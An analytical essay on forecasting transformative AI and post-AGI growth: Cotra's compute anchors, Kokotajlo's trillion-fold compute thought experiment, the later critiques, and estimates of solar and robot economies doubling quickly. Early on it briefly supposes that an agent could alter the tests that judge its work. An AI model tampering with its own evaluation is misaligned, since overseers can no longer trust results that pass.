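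The AI agents that companies sell in 2026 fit parts of both accounts. Most consist of a language model that receives a task, then repeatedly uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, looks at the results and decides what to do next. Drexler was right about much of how companies develop and use these models. They train a model in one place and then run many copies, whose parameters usually stay fixed while they work. Customers mostly set tasks that end, and AI systems do a growing share of the work of developing their successors, under human direction.

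He was less accurate about the model itself. He expected developers to build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones, but a single general model now translates, writes programs and plans its own work. Customers have also been eager to buy agents that need little supervision. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, so the models practise pursuing a goal through many steps. In these respects, the models have become more like the agents that Ring and Orseau studied.

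How well each account fits also depends on the job. A model that translates a letter has almost no way to affect how anyone judges the translation, so Drexler's account describes it well. An agent that works for days on the computer that runs its tests is more like the robot with 100 parcels and a camera within reach. Its developers would be wise to keep the tests where the agent cannot alter them, even if they doubt that it cares about reward.

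## What could be built with a trillion times more compute

Ring and Orseau put no limit on their ideal agents' computation, so their results don't show how much computing power a real system would need. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that amount in a draft report. She asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. A year later the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo supposed instead that developers already had a trillion times more compute and asked what they could build with it, which is much closer to exploratory engineering.

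### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods known in 2020, and then when somebody could pay for it. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so she used the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible and considered several ways to count the computation needed to produce something like it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the median and the weight of each of these "anchors":

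| Anchor | What training would take | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Roughly what a brain computes between birth and age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
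| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | More than any of these | | 10% |

The "horizon" is the amount of experience needed during training to determine whether a change to the network helped. This is immediate for a network that predicts the next word but might take months for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her estimate.

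For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's. Together they would perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

The first three anchors in the table carry 30 per cent of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60 per cent. The halfway point is therefore a little above 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Kokotajlo measured Cotra's published graph with a ruler and put the halfway point at about 10³⁵ FLOP.

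A rough calculation for 2050 shows how the second half of the model works. Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that each dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The price of compute would then halve every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy about 1,000 times as much by 2050. Spending would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output, which would be about $500 billion in 2050 if that economy grew by 3 per cent a year. The largest project could then afford

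5 × 10¹¹ dollars × 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar = 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Better algorithms would meanwhile reduce the compute needed by up to about a thousandfold for the middle anchors. A model that needed 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods would need only 10³² in 2050, which the largest project could just afford. The full model gave a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released her report, that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". Kokotajlo still thought the report was the best work on the subject, and he searched it for the assumption on which he and Cotra differed most.

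### A gift of 10³⁵ FLOP

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asks readers to imagine that a "Compute Fairy" visits the Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and data connections to match. Over the next five years, developers have the same ideas they had in reality. DeepMind had used about 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI had used a similar amount for GPT-3. In the scenario, each can use 10³⁵ FLOP.

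At the price Cotra assumed for 2025, that much compute would cost about $2.5 × 10¹⁷, roughly 2,000 times what the world produces in a year. Kokotajlo set the cost aside, much as Drexler had set aside the lack of tools for placing atoms, and sketched five projects.

OmegaStar is an enlarged AlphaStar. AlphaStar had about 10⁸ parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses. OmegaStar would have ten million times as many, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain. It would play all 30,000 games in the online shop Steam, each for as long as AlphaStar had played StarCraft, and would also learn to predict text, pictures and video.

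Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on 10¹⁷ pieces of text, sound and video. People then write a library of small functions for it, such as splitting a vague question into precise ones, searching the web or scoring a text for accuracy. Larger functions call smaller ones. A fact-checking function, for example, extracts the claims from each paragraph, searches for evidence on each and compares the results. Kokotajlo called a large set of such functions a bureaucracy. He would run many bureaucracies, keep the best and breed new ones from them.

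Crystal Nights, named after a short story by Greg Egan, would repeat evolution in a virtual world. Cotra estimated that this would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, a million times more than the scenario allows, so Kokotajlo listed ways to be more efficient than nature. Developers could start with large-brained land animals, let big brains develop without needing extra food, and place monoliths around the world that dispense food to creatures that solve puzzles.

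Skunkworks uses the extra compute for engineering. Each simulation of, say, a rocket engine gets a million times more compute, and a search program tries 1,000 variations of the design in each of 1,000 generations, which together account for the factor of a trillion. As a small precedent, NASA had flown antennas designed by an evolutionary program. In tests, a pair of them reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair designed by a contractor.

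The last project, Neuromorph, builds a simulated brain from a scan of a real one. No scan would be detailed enough, so a program fills in the rest with biologically plausible guesses and searches through variations until one learns to do something interesting.

### Checking the sums

Most of Kokotajlo's compute budgets come out close to his figures when recalculated, but there are exceptions. If an OmegaStar-sized network needs 10³⁰ FLOP per game, then 30,000 games take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is nearer a third of the budget than the tenth he stated.

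GPT-7 is a tighter fit. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training it takes 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, already more than half the budget. Kokotajlo then wanted 50,000 bureaucracies in each of 50,000 generations. Each would make 10⁸ function calls, or about three years' worth at one call a second. He multiplied these by the number of parameters and by six operations per parameter:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁷ × 6 = 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

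This compute alone exceeds the budget. A reader pointed out that the six should be a two, because the other four operations are needed only in training. Kokotajlo accepted the correction, which lowers the compute needed to 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. With training included, the project needs 1.1 × 10³⁵ FLOP, which is close enough to the budget for an estimate of this kind.

The same reader noticed a larger problem. The calculation allows one token for each function call, but a call that checks a fact has to read and write far more than that. At 1,000 tokens per call, the evolutionary stage would take 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, 500 times the whole budget. To fit into the 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP left after training, it would have to shrink to about 1,400 bureaucracies and 1,400 generations. That is still a big experiment, but nothing in the design shows whether 1,400 generations, or even 50,000, would be enough.

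For Neuromorph, he used the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a detailed set of equations for how a neuron fires, which takes about 1.2 million operations per neuron per second. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and a year has 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a simulated year costs

(1.2 × 10⁶) × (8.6 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Kokotajlo rounded this up to 10²⁵ per brain. His 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains would then use 10³⁵. Without the rounding, they would use a third as much.

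The arithmetic is right, but a margin of three is small for a design this uncertain, whereas Drexler relied on large margins. Each brain gets one year of experience, which is too little to make it much use in a laboratory. Running them all to the age of 20 would take six or seven times the available compute. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on the brain's computing power, also told Kokotajlo that more detailed neuron models existed. Crystal Nights has no margin, since it falls short by a factor of a million and relies on guesses to make up the difference.

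### What it needs and what it could buy

Suppose a town has £10 million to get people across a river. If the council asks an engineer what a tunnel would cost and is told £40 million, it may conclude that the town cannot afford a crossing. It would hear about bridges and ferries if it asked what £10 million could buy instead.

A reader's review of Kokotajlo's essay made much the same point about AI. People usually imagine a technology and ask how much compute it would require. This assumes that the technology would be a sensible use of the compute, but there may be an easier way to get the same result, or a better version that uses the same amount. Such alternatives are easier to see if people fix the amount of compute first and then ask what they could build with it. The reviewer thought asking the question this way was valuable and the essay's five examples much less so.

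A developer with the 10⁴¹ FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor would be unlikely to spend it copying nature's methods at nature's efficiency. The figure is useful as a very generous allowance. Epoch AI suggests reading her whole forecast similarly, as a "soft upper bound", because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to make transformative AI.

In Kokotajlo's version, the amount needed is the cost of the cheapest design that works. The chance that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough is therefore

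1 − (the chance that every design fails at 10³⁵ FLOP).

If there were only these five designs, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. This is Drexler's argument from alternative designs, and it has the same weakness, which is that the chances may not be independent. OmegaStar and GPT-7 both depend on neural networks continuing to improve as they grow, so they could fail together. All five might fail if transformative AI needs some mental structure too rare for any of these searches to find. This was the main way Kokotajlo could imagine being wrong.

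### From 80 per cent to a date

Kokotajlo estimated a 90 per cent chance that transformative AI would appear in the fairy's world by the end of 2020. Judging only by the designs, he would have said 99 per cent, but he allowed for unknown problems and other people's opinions. He inferred from Cotra's median that her answer was about 50 per cent. He later lowered his own estimate to 80 per cent.

That difference changes Cotra's forecast considerably. Her distribution has half its probability below 10³⁵ FLOP. Raising that to 80 per cent without changing the shape of the lower half means multiplying every cumulative probability below 10³⁵ by 80/50 = 1.6. The old 30 per cent mark then becomes the 48 per cent mark. Her 30 per cent mark fell a little after 2040, so the new median is about 2040, ten years earlier than hers.

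This change involved no new evidence about chips, prices or spending. Cotra uses trends to convert an amount of compute into a year, so a different opinion about feasibility changes the date. Carlsmith's answer was 65 per cent, which would multiply her probabilities by 1.3 and move the median to her old 38 per cent mark, in the mid-2040s.

Nearly everyone who answered Kokotajlo's online poll agreed with him. This surprised him, because he had expected many answers between 10 and 50 per cent. But the respondents were an unusual group, since they had all chosen to read a long post about hypothetical supercomputers and answer its poll, and he soon met several people who gave lower numbers.

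### A worm for three dollars

The researcher Rohin Shah tested Neuromorph against a much smaller brain. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists mapped its wiring in the 1980s. Shah allowed each simulated worm a day of experience and ran 100 generations of 100 worms, with the same neuron model as Kokotajlo:

302 × 86,400 seconds × (1.2 × 10⁶) × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

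This would have cost about $3 at the time. Shah asked why nobody had used the method to make a convincing worm if it worked well enough to produce an intelligent human-sized brain.

Kokotajlo replied that small brains are harder to imitate, neuron for neuron, than large ones. Each worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes may give every neuron its own instructions. The human genome is far too short to do that for 86 billion neurons and must rely on general rules, which a search could find more easily. He also said that he wanted a brain-like network that worked, not a copy of anyone's brain, and that researchers who study worms might have had little reason to build a merely worm-like network. But Suzuki and colleagues had already used an evolutionary program in 2005 to fit a worm model, which showed some worm-like behaviour.

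The reply about genes is plausible but does not remove the difficulty. Even if worms are a thousand times harder than their size suggests, the most Kokotajlo would accept, the experiment would cost only $3,000. Shah expected problems with details the plan left open, such as how the neurons connect and how signals get in and out. If the designer guesses these details, the simulation will probably produce gibberish, and if a program has to search over all of them, it will soon run out of compute. Shah said that answering his examples would not change his mind, because people find the really troublesome details only by trying to build the thing.

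Shah's objection is strong because it uses an experiment that people could run. Exploratory engineers can rarely test a full design, but they can sometimes test a small version, and a failure there is informative. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate for Neuromorph and called it the least likely of the five, though he still gave it better than even odds.

### Whether twelve orders of magnitude bear on six

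In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Shimi, Collman and Perret objected that the essay mattered only if developers could plausibly get a trillion times more compute in a short time. Kokotajlo answered that he had never assumed this and did not believe it. He argued that if twelve orders of magnitude more compute would very probably be enough, six are more likely to be enough than they would otherwise seem, and developers might reach six fairly soon.

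One reviewer objected that showing how to make something for a trillion dollars is no reason to think it can be made for a million. Kokotajlo replied with an analogy. Someone who knows nothing about bridges thinks that one planned for his town might need anything from a hundred tons of steel to a billion. He then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. He rules out the largest estimates, and all the smaller ones become more likely, including the very small ones.

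Another participant in the discussion used an example with two coins to show that this is not always right. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, he scores 2 if the second is heads and 3 if it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Someone then sees that the second coin is heads, which rules out a 3. Sharing out the missing 25 per cent in proportion would raise the chance of a 1 to about 67 per cent, but it is still 50, because the coins are independent. Similarly, a person may think that transformative AI will be possible with little compute only if a particular clever trick works. Learning that brute force would succeed at 10³⁵ FLOP gives that person no reason to change their estimate of whether the trick works.

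This objection applies to the ten-year shift, because Kokotajlo spread his extra 30 percentage points proportionally over everything below 10³⁵ FLOP. If they all belong between Cotra's old 30 per cent mark and 10³⁵ FLOP, the new median falls at her old 38 per cent mark, which is about 2045. The shift is then six or seven years.

Kokotajlo's better argument was about how to spread probability over the orders of magnitude of extra compute that might be needed. Someone who gives 80 per cent to twelve orders or fewer but only 20 per cent to six or fewer must put an average of 10 per cent on each order from seven to twelve. That leaves 20 per cent for thirteen orders and everything beyond. Such a person is claiming to know that eleven is much more likely than thirteen, although nobody has experience with either. This does not prove that six orders are enough, but it makes it hard to accept his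 answer for twelve and dismiss the possibility for six.

### Inputs without outcomes

The reader who had praised the change of question complained that the designs give plenty of detail about their inputs but almost none about their outputs. Skunkworks, for instance, uses a trillion times more compute for engineering simulations but does not specify what engineers could then make. An aerospace engineer added that his work often lacked good measurements, for example of how propellant sloshes in a weightless tank, and that no computer can supply them. Kokotajlo largely agreed.

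The same reader suggested imagining the bureaucracies at 2020 scale. GPT-3's training budget would have been enough for about 1,600 generations of 1,600 bureaucracies, each making 10,000 calls. Nobody had thought this worth doing. If that sounds unexciting, 50,000 generations with GPT-7 may impress people mainly because the numbers are bigger.

Kokotajlo replied that he had the missing arguments but had left them out, partly for length. Scaling laws suggested that a model well short of GPT-7 would already be close to the best possible at predicting text, and larger models had shown abilities that smaller ones lacked, such as learning a task from a few examples. He was also reluctant to publish a persuasive recipe for dangerous AI, which was one reason he chose twelve orders of magnitude instead of six.

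Carlsmith suggested a historical test. Someone in an earlier decade could also have listed exciting things to do with a trillion times more compute, and might have concluded that transformative AI was near. Kokotajlo thought the test was fair to Neuromorph and Skunkworks, which did poorly on it. But he pointed out that nobody before about 2010 had measured how language models improve with size, and that a description of GPT-7 would have meant little to experts then.

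Both answers have some force, but they leave a gap that Tsiolkovsky did not face. His equation gave a final speed that he could compare with orbital speed. A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next word, but no equation leads from that to a change the size of the Industrial Revolution, so readers had to use their own judgement for the last step. Kokotajlo acknowledged this when he called the post an intuition pump and "a lot more subjective and hand-wavy" than a list of corrections to Cotra's report would have been.

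### How far developers had come by 2026

The largest training run with a published estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 5,000 times Kokotajlo's starting point of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.7 of the twelve orders of magnitude in a trillion. Companies no longer disclose these figures for most of their best models, so some models may have used more. Cotra's assumptions had implied 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2025, close to the published estimate.

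Cotra was much less accurate about algorithms. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports John Crox's comparison of her forecast with data from Epoch AI. She had expected "effective compute", meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is a difference of about 230-fold. Most of it came from algorithms, whose efficiency roughly tripled each year, while Cotra had expected growth of about 30 per cent a year.

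Her figure came mainly from one paper, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought researchers would improve faster on a fixed benchmark than on a task nobody had yet performed. Later research suggested that progress was instead slow on easy tasks, where researchers had already found the simple improvements, and fast on hard ones. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

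Efficiency matters here because both she and Kokotajlo measured compute in terms of 2020's methods. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was worth

5 × 10²⁶ × 3⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

to a developer with the methods of 2020. By that measure, developers have covered about six of the twelve orders of magnitude. The conversion is rough, since estimates of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Still, Kokotajlo had predicted that if six orders were enough, transformative AI would arrive by 2030. AI has not yet brought a change like the Industrial Revolution, but his deadline is still more than three years away.

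Kokotajlo sketched the GPT-7 bureaucracy in March 2021, when GPT-3 could manage only basic programming. Much of it is now ordinary software. AI agents browse the web, run programs, and split jobs into parts for other copies of the same model. Developers use one model to score another's answers. Agents on long tasks write notes for themselves and reread a file of instructions, much like the notes to a future self and the "mission statement" in Kokotajlo's sketch.

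However, he had imagined these abilities in a world with 10³⁵ FLOP, and developers reached them with around a two-hundred-millionth of that. They found methods that needed less compute, including training models directly to use tools and finish long tasks, much as researchers found ways to reduce the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048.

The evolutionary part exists only on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, tests the results and builds on the best ones. It evolves pieces of code, whereas Kokotajlo wanted to breed whole bureaucracies that had each worked for years. Agents also don't usually retrain themselves on their own notes as they work.

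For OmegaStar, Kokotajlo would have trained a network on games and then added text. Developers worked in the reverse order, beginning with text and later using reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and computer tasks. They have published nothing close to the single brain-sized network he proposed, which would master 30,000 games. Crystal Nights and Neuromorph remain sketches.

### How the two forecasters changed their methods

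*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved Cotra's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. She lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, gave more weight to the idea that training with quick feedback could be enough, and took account of surprisingly fast progress. She also relied less on comparisons with biology and more on what language models could do.

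A later criticism suggests that this direction was sensible. Cotra had estimated that AI methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026), pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same number in 2000 or 2040. They had little to do with the algorithms of 2020, which were supposed to be the starting point.

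Kokotajlo at first kept Cotra's model but put in the values he believed, which he recalled gave a median of around 2030. A critic asked what use a model was if it could produce either 2030 or 2050, and whether he had chosen settings to match a hunch. Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had changed his hunches more than his hunches had shaped his settings, though he granted that intuition still played a central part. The model was sensitive to its inputs. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension, which let AI speed up AI research, gave a median of 2043, but when Crox put in Epoch AI's measured growth rates, the median moved to 2030.

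The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo went on to lead, has made more use of a measure that did not exist in 2021. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Forecasters can extend that trend without first deciding how many FLOP a mind requires. They still have to decide what task length is enough, and Alexander reports the group's guess that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

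## Industry and spaceflight after human-level AI

People who expect AI to match human workers are imagining a gift of skilled labour, much as Kokotajlo imagined a gift of computing power. Many of them expect that labour to transform the physical world quickly. Cotra, for example, thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably take a year or two to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that fly near the speed of light. In their July 2026 essay for Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho quote her and complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult such technologies are to develop.

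Denain and Ho propose adding an explicit assumption about AI to exploratory engineering. An analyst would first define one technology precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. She would then specify the AI, including how many copies there are and what machinery they control. She might assume, for example, that each copy can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, a GPU used in data centres. Finally, she would estimate how long the AI copies would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. She could repeat the estimate with different assumptions about the AI to find out which assumptions matter.

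### Dismantling Mercury

Denain and Ho borrowed the example of the probe from *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how people could send self-copying machines to every galaxy still within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. If humans could cross between galaxies fairly easily, aliens from millions of galaxies could have reached Earth by now.

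They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people perform. They therefore allowed themselves self-copying machines and AI, since cells copy themselves and brains think, and expected both to be available at some point in the next few millennia.

The replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, would weigh 30 grams, including its computer and arms. This estimate is based on nature, where an acorn of about a gram can build an oak tree. The upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a detailed design that Freitas published in 1980. A fixed launcher powered by sunlight would fire the probe, which would carry only the fuel it needed to stop. The last two columns below show how long all the launches would take if they used the whole output of a swarm of solar collectors surrounding the Sun.

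| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass, 30 g replicator | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

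The fission rocket looks like the most cautious choice, but it has to burn its own structure as it brakes, shrinking from 35 tonnes to 30 grams. By the rocket equation, it would still be moving at more than a fifth of the speed of light when it was down to 10 kilograms, which is lighter than any uranium reactor ever built. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their claim to be conservative may be weakest here. They point to other ways of stopping, such as a magnetic sail, which they left out of the calculation.

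To build the swarm, they would take the planet Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface, where sunlight delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. A third of this becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power throws material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram:

(9 × 10⁹ W × 1/3 × 1/10) ÷ (9 × 10⁶ J/kg) ≈ 33 kg per second.

Five years of mining Mercury yields 5.3 million tonnes of material. Half of it is suitable for solar collectors, enough to make roughly 670 square kilometres of them at about 3.9 kilograms per square metre, and these collectors power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that turning mined material into working collectors takes five years. They calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

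They say the details matter little as long as the loop works. That is true of some details but not of the five-year delay. Each square kilometre of collectors can supply material for about 135 more a year, so the long-run growth rate g satisfies

g = 135e^(−5g)

which gives g ≈ 0.98, or growth of about 2.7-fold a year. If the mining used energy ten times less efficiently, the job would take only about two-thirds longer. If the delay were 50 years, it would take about seven times as long.

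Heat is a greater difficulty. Throwing a kilogram off Mercury uses a tenth of the available energy, which leaves about 80 megajoules per kilogram for processing and waste. Some of that would be stored in chemical bonds, but most would become heat, and only about 8 megajoules are needed to vaporise a kilogram of cold iron. If all this heat had to escape from Mercury's surface at 1,000 degrees Celsius, dismantling the planet would take tens of thousands of years. The builders could do most of the processing in orbit and spread the heat over huge radiators, but the paper doesn't include these and mentions only a concern about cooling the core.

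A delay of tens of thousands of years matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what would follow human-level AI, though it makes no difference to the argument about aliens, who have had billions of years. Denain and Ho say Armstrong and Sandberg's paper argues that humanity could launch the project "within decades", but the paper's 31 years begin only once people have the automated mining equipment.

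### A solar industry that builds itself

Denain and Ho could find only one public example of the work they want, a study of energy by Damon Binder, a physicist at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (2026), Binder asks how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another like it. He assumes that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and that it has plenty of robots to direct.

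A solar farm today takes about a year to repay the energy spent on making it, largely because its owners want it to last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, Binder argues, a panel needs to last only a year, so he makes every layer as thin as possible. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, much like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A machine would unroll the film and fix it to the ground with steel staples. Averaged over day and night at a sunny site, a square metre would deliver

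200 W of sunlight × 25% efficiency × 0.8 for dirt, heat and other losses = 40 W.

Power also has to reach its users and be available at night. Binder adds copper cables, converters, a 1,000-kilometre aluminium power line on steel towers, and batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust.

| Part of the system | Energy to make it (MJ per watt delivered) |
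|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.572 |
| Batteries | 0.174 |
| Total | 0.900 |

A watt of power delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system takes 0.900 ÷ 0.0864 = 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Nearly two-thirds of that energy is for moving the electricity, so a factory beside the panels would need a much smaller system.

The factories that make all this take energy to build as well, and when growth is faster there is less time to use each factory before the next one is due. Binder sizes a plant for each of 36 processes and finds that the growth rate g, per day, satisfies

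g(10.4 + 154g) = 1.

The solution is about 0.054, so the system doubles every 13 days. Delays in building the factories and processing materials raise the doubling time to 16 days. If the factories were as heavy as today's, it would be 32 days without those delays.

Binder assumes that robots do the labour, each drawing about a kilowatt and taking as long as a human crew would. One robot needs 24 hours to put up a tonne of transmission tower. This work uses negligible energy, but the robots have to be manufactured. Binder acknowledges that robots, vehicles and computer chips need long supply chains, and that their production might grow more slowly than energy production. His result is therefore a limit on how fast one industry could grow, and it shows that energy alone would not prevent the economy from doubling in weeks.

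The plant designs are less certain than the physics. Binder had the language model Claude work out the lightest plant for each process and estimate how long it would take to build. As a check, he compared the ten most important plants with existing industries. Most were one to six times lighter for the same work, but the transport fleet was 19 times lighter because he expects it to run around the clock. Even so, the 32-day figure suggests errors in the plant designs would not change the answer from weeks to years.

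### What doubling does

Small differences in doubling time produce enormous differences in a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 16 days | About 7 million-fold |
| 4 weeks | 8,192-fold |
| 6 months | Fourfold |
| 1 year | Twofold |
| 4 years | 1.2-fold |

Doubling every four weeks gives thirteen doublings in a year, or growth by a factor of 8,192. Nobody could keep this up for a year starting from today's energy system, because people use about 18 terawatts (trillion watts), and 8,192 times that is nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

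Growth from a small start could last longer. At 16 days per doubling, one square kilometre of Binder's panels would grow to match the world's present power supply in about ten months. The panels would cover all the land on Earth four and a half months later, but materials would run short before then. By Binder's figures, the system would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, before it reached 100 terawatts. He thinks manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater and design cells without caesium. Tin would run short at about 1,000 terawatts.

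Waste heat also limits energy use on Earth. Covering the world's land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts. If nuclear reactors supplied the same power, they would add about 12 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, around three times the warming effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Solar panels would add less heat because the sunlight would have arrived anyway, but dark panels on pale desert would still absorb more of it than bare sand does.

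### Robots and whole economies

Binder estimates much slower growth for the economy as a whole. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, he uses American government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could expand if robots did all the work and owners reinvested everything. A $30,000 robot working day and night in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But robots also need mines, steel mills and buildings, which take longer to reproduce themselves. With construction delays and poorer ores included, the economy would double in 9 to 14 months. If people consumed a realistic share of the output, doubling would take 14 to 26 months.

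These figures use production methods from 2017. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, Binder leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, allows cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brings back older methods that used more labour and less machinery. The doubling time falls to between four and eight months. He also assumes that permits take no time and that robots build as fast as anyone ever has.

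The existing economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to start growing at those rates. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI arrived, and two more to double again.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, reaches a similar starting point by simpler means. American factories produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of buildings and equipment, so they could make their own replacements in about two years. Skilled AI management could shorten this to a year or less, though an appendix concludes with an estimate of "a few years". Before robots took over the work, AI could also raise output about tenfold by directing human workers and organising firms better.

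Forethought expects growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply, until the number of robots doubles in days or weeks. It cites fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. These examples show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but rats eat food that plants have already made and don't need chip factories to reproduce. Forethought also extends price trends for manufactured goods across a billionfold increase in the number of robots. Depending on the trend chosen, the doubling time falls to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last figure is impossible, so the method cannot be reliable over such a range.

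### Weak links and slow experiments

Economists have mostly expected much less from AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, model production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the slowest ones limit total output. Suppose a year-long project consists of six months of design and six months of testing. If AI makes design a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over six months.

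Binder answers that people freed from other tasks can move to the ones that machines cannot do. If humans still had to handle one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This is a good reply where labour is the bottleneck and people can learn the work, but it does not help with steps that take a fixed time however many people work on them. Binder himself lists several that robots could not speed up, including waiting for concrete to harden and tuning a new chip factory.

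His solar design has another gap, because the catalyst in its batteries has to work for a year and experimenters have run it for only hundreds of hours. A full test would take a year, long enough for an industry that doubles every 16 days to double nearly 23 times. Engineers could test the catalyst at higher temperatures to speed up the wear, or use a simpler one that lowers the battery's efficiency from about 55 to 50 per cent. So this gap is not serious, but other new technologies may have no such substitute.

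Readers of Binder's series on the forum LessWrong raised further doubts. One thought advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted he had not investigated this in detail. Another asked who would buy so many goods. Growth could continue if people competed to build weapons or remake the world, but that possibility is not evidence that it would.

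Binder argues that if one country restricted the robots, others would overtake it, and some government would eventually allow them. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, reports his view that yearly doubling is possible even under heavy regulation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This criticism seems right for the doubling times, which are calculated from materials and machines. Binder's argument about competition does address likelihood, but it depends on a judgement about governments that cannot be checked against a table of industries.

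### Epoch AI's three objections

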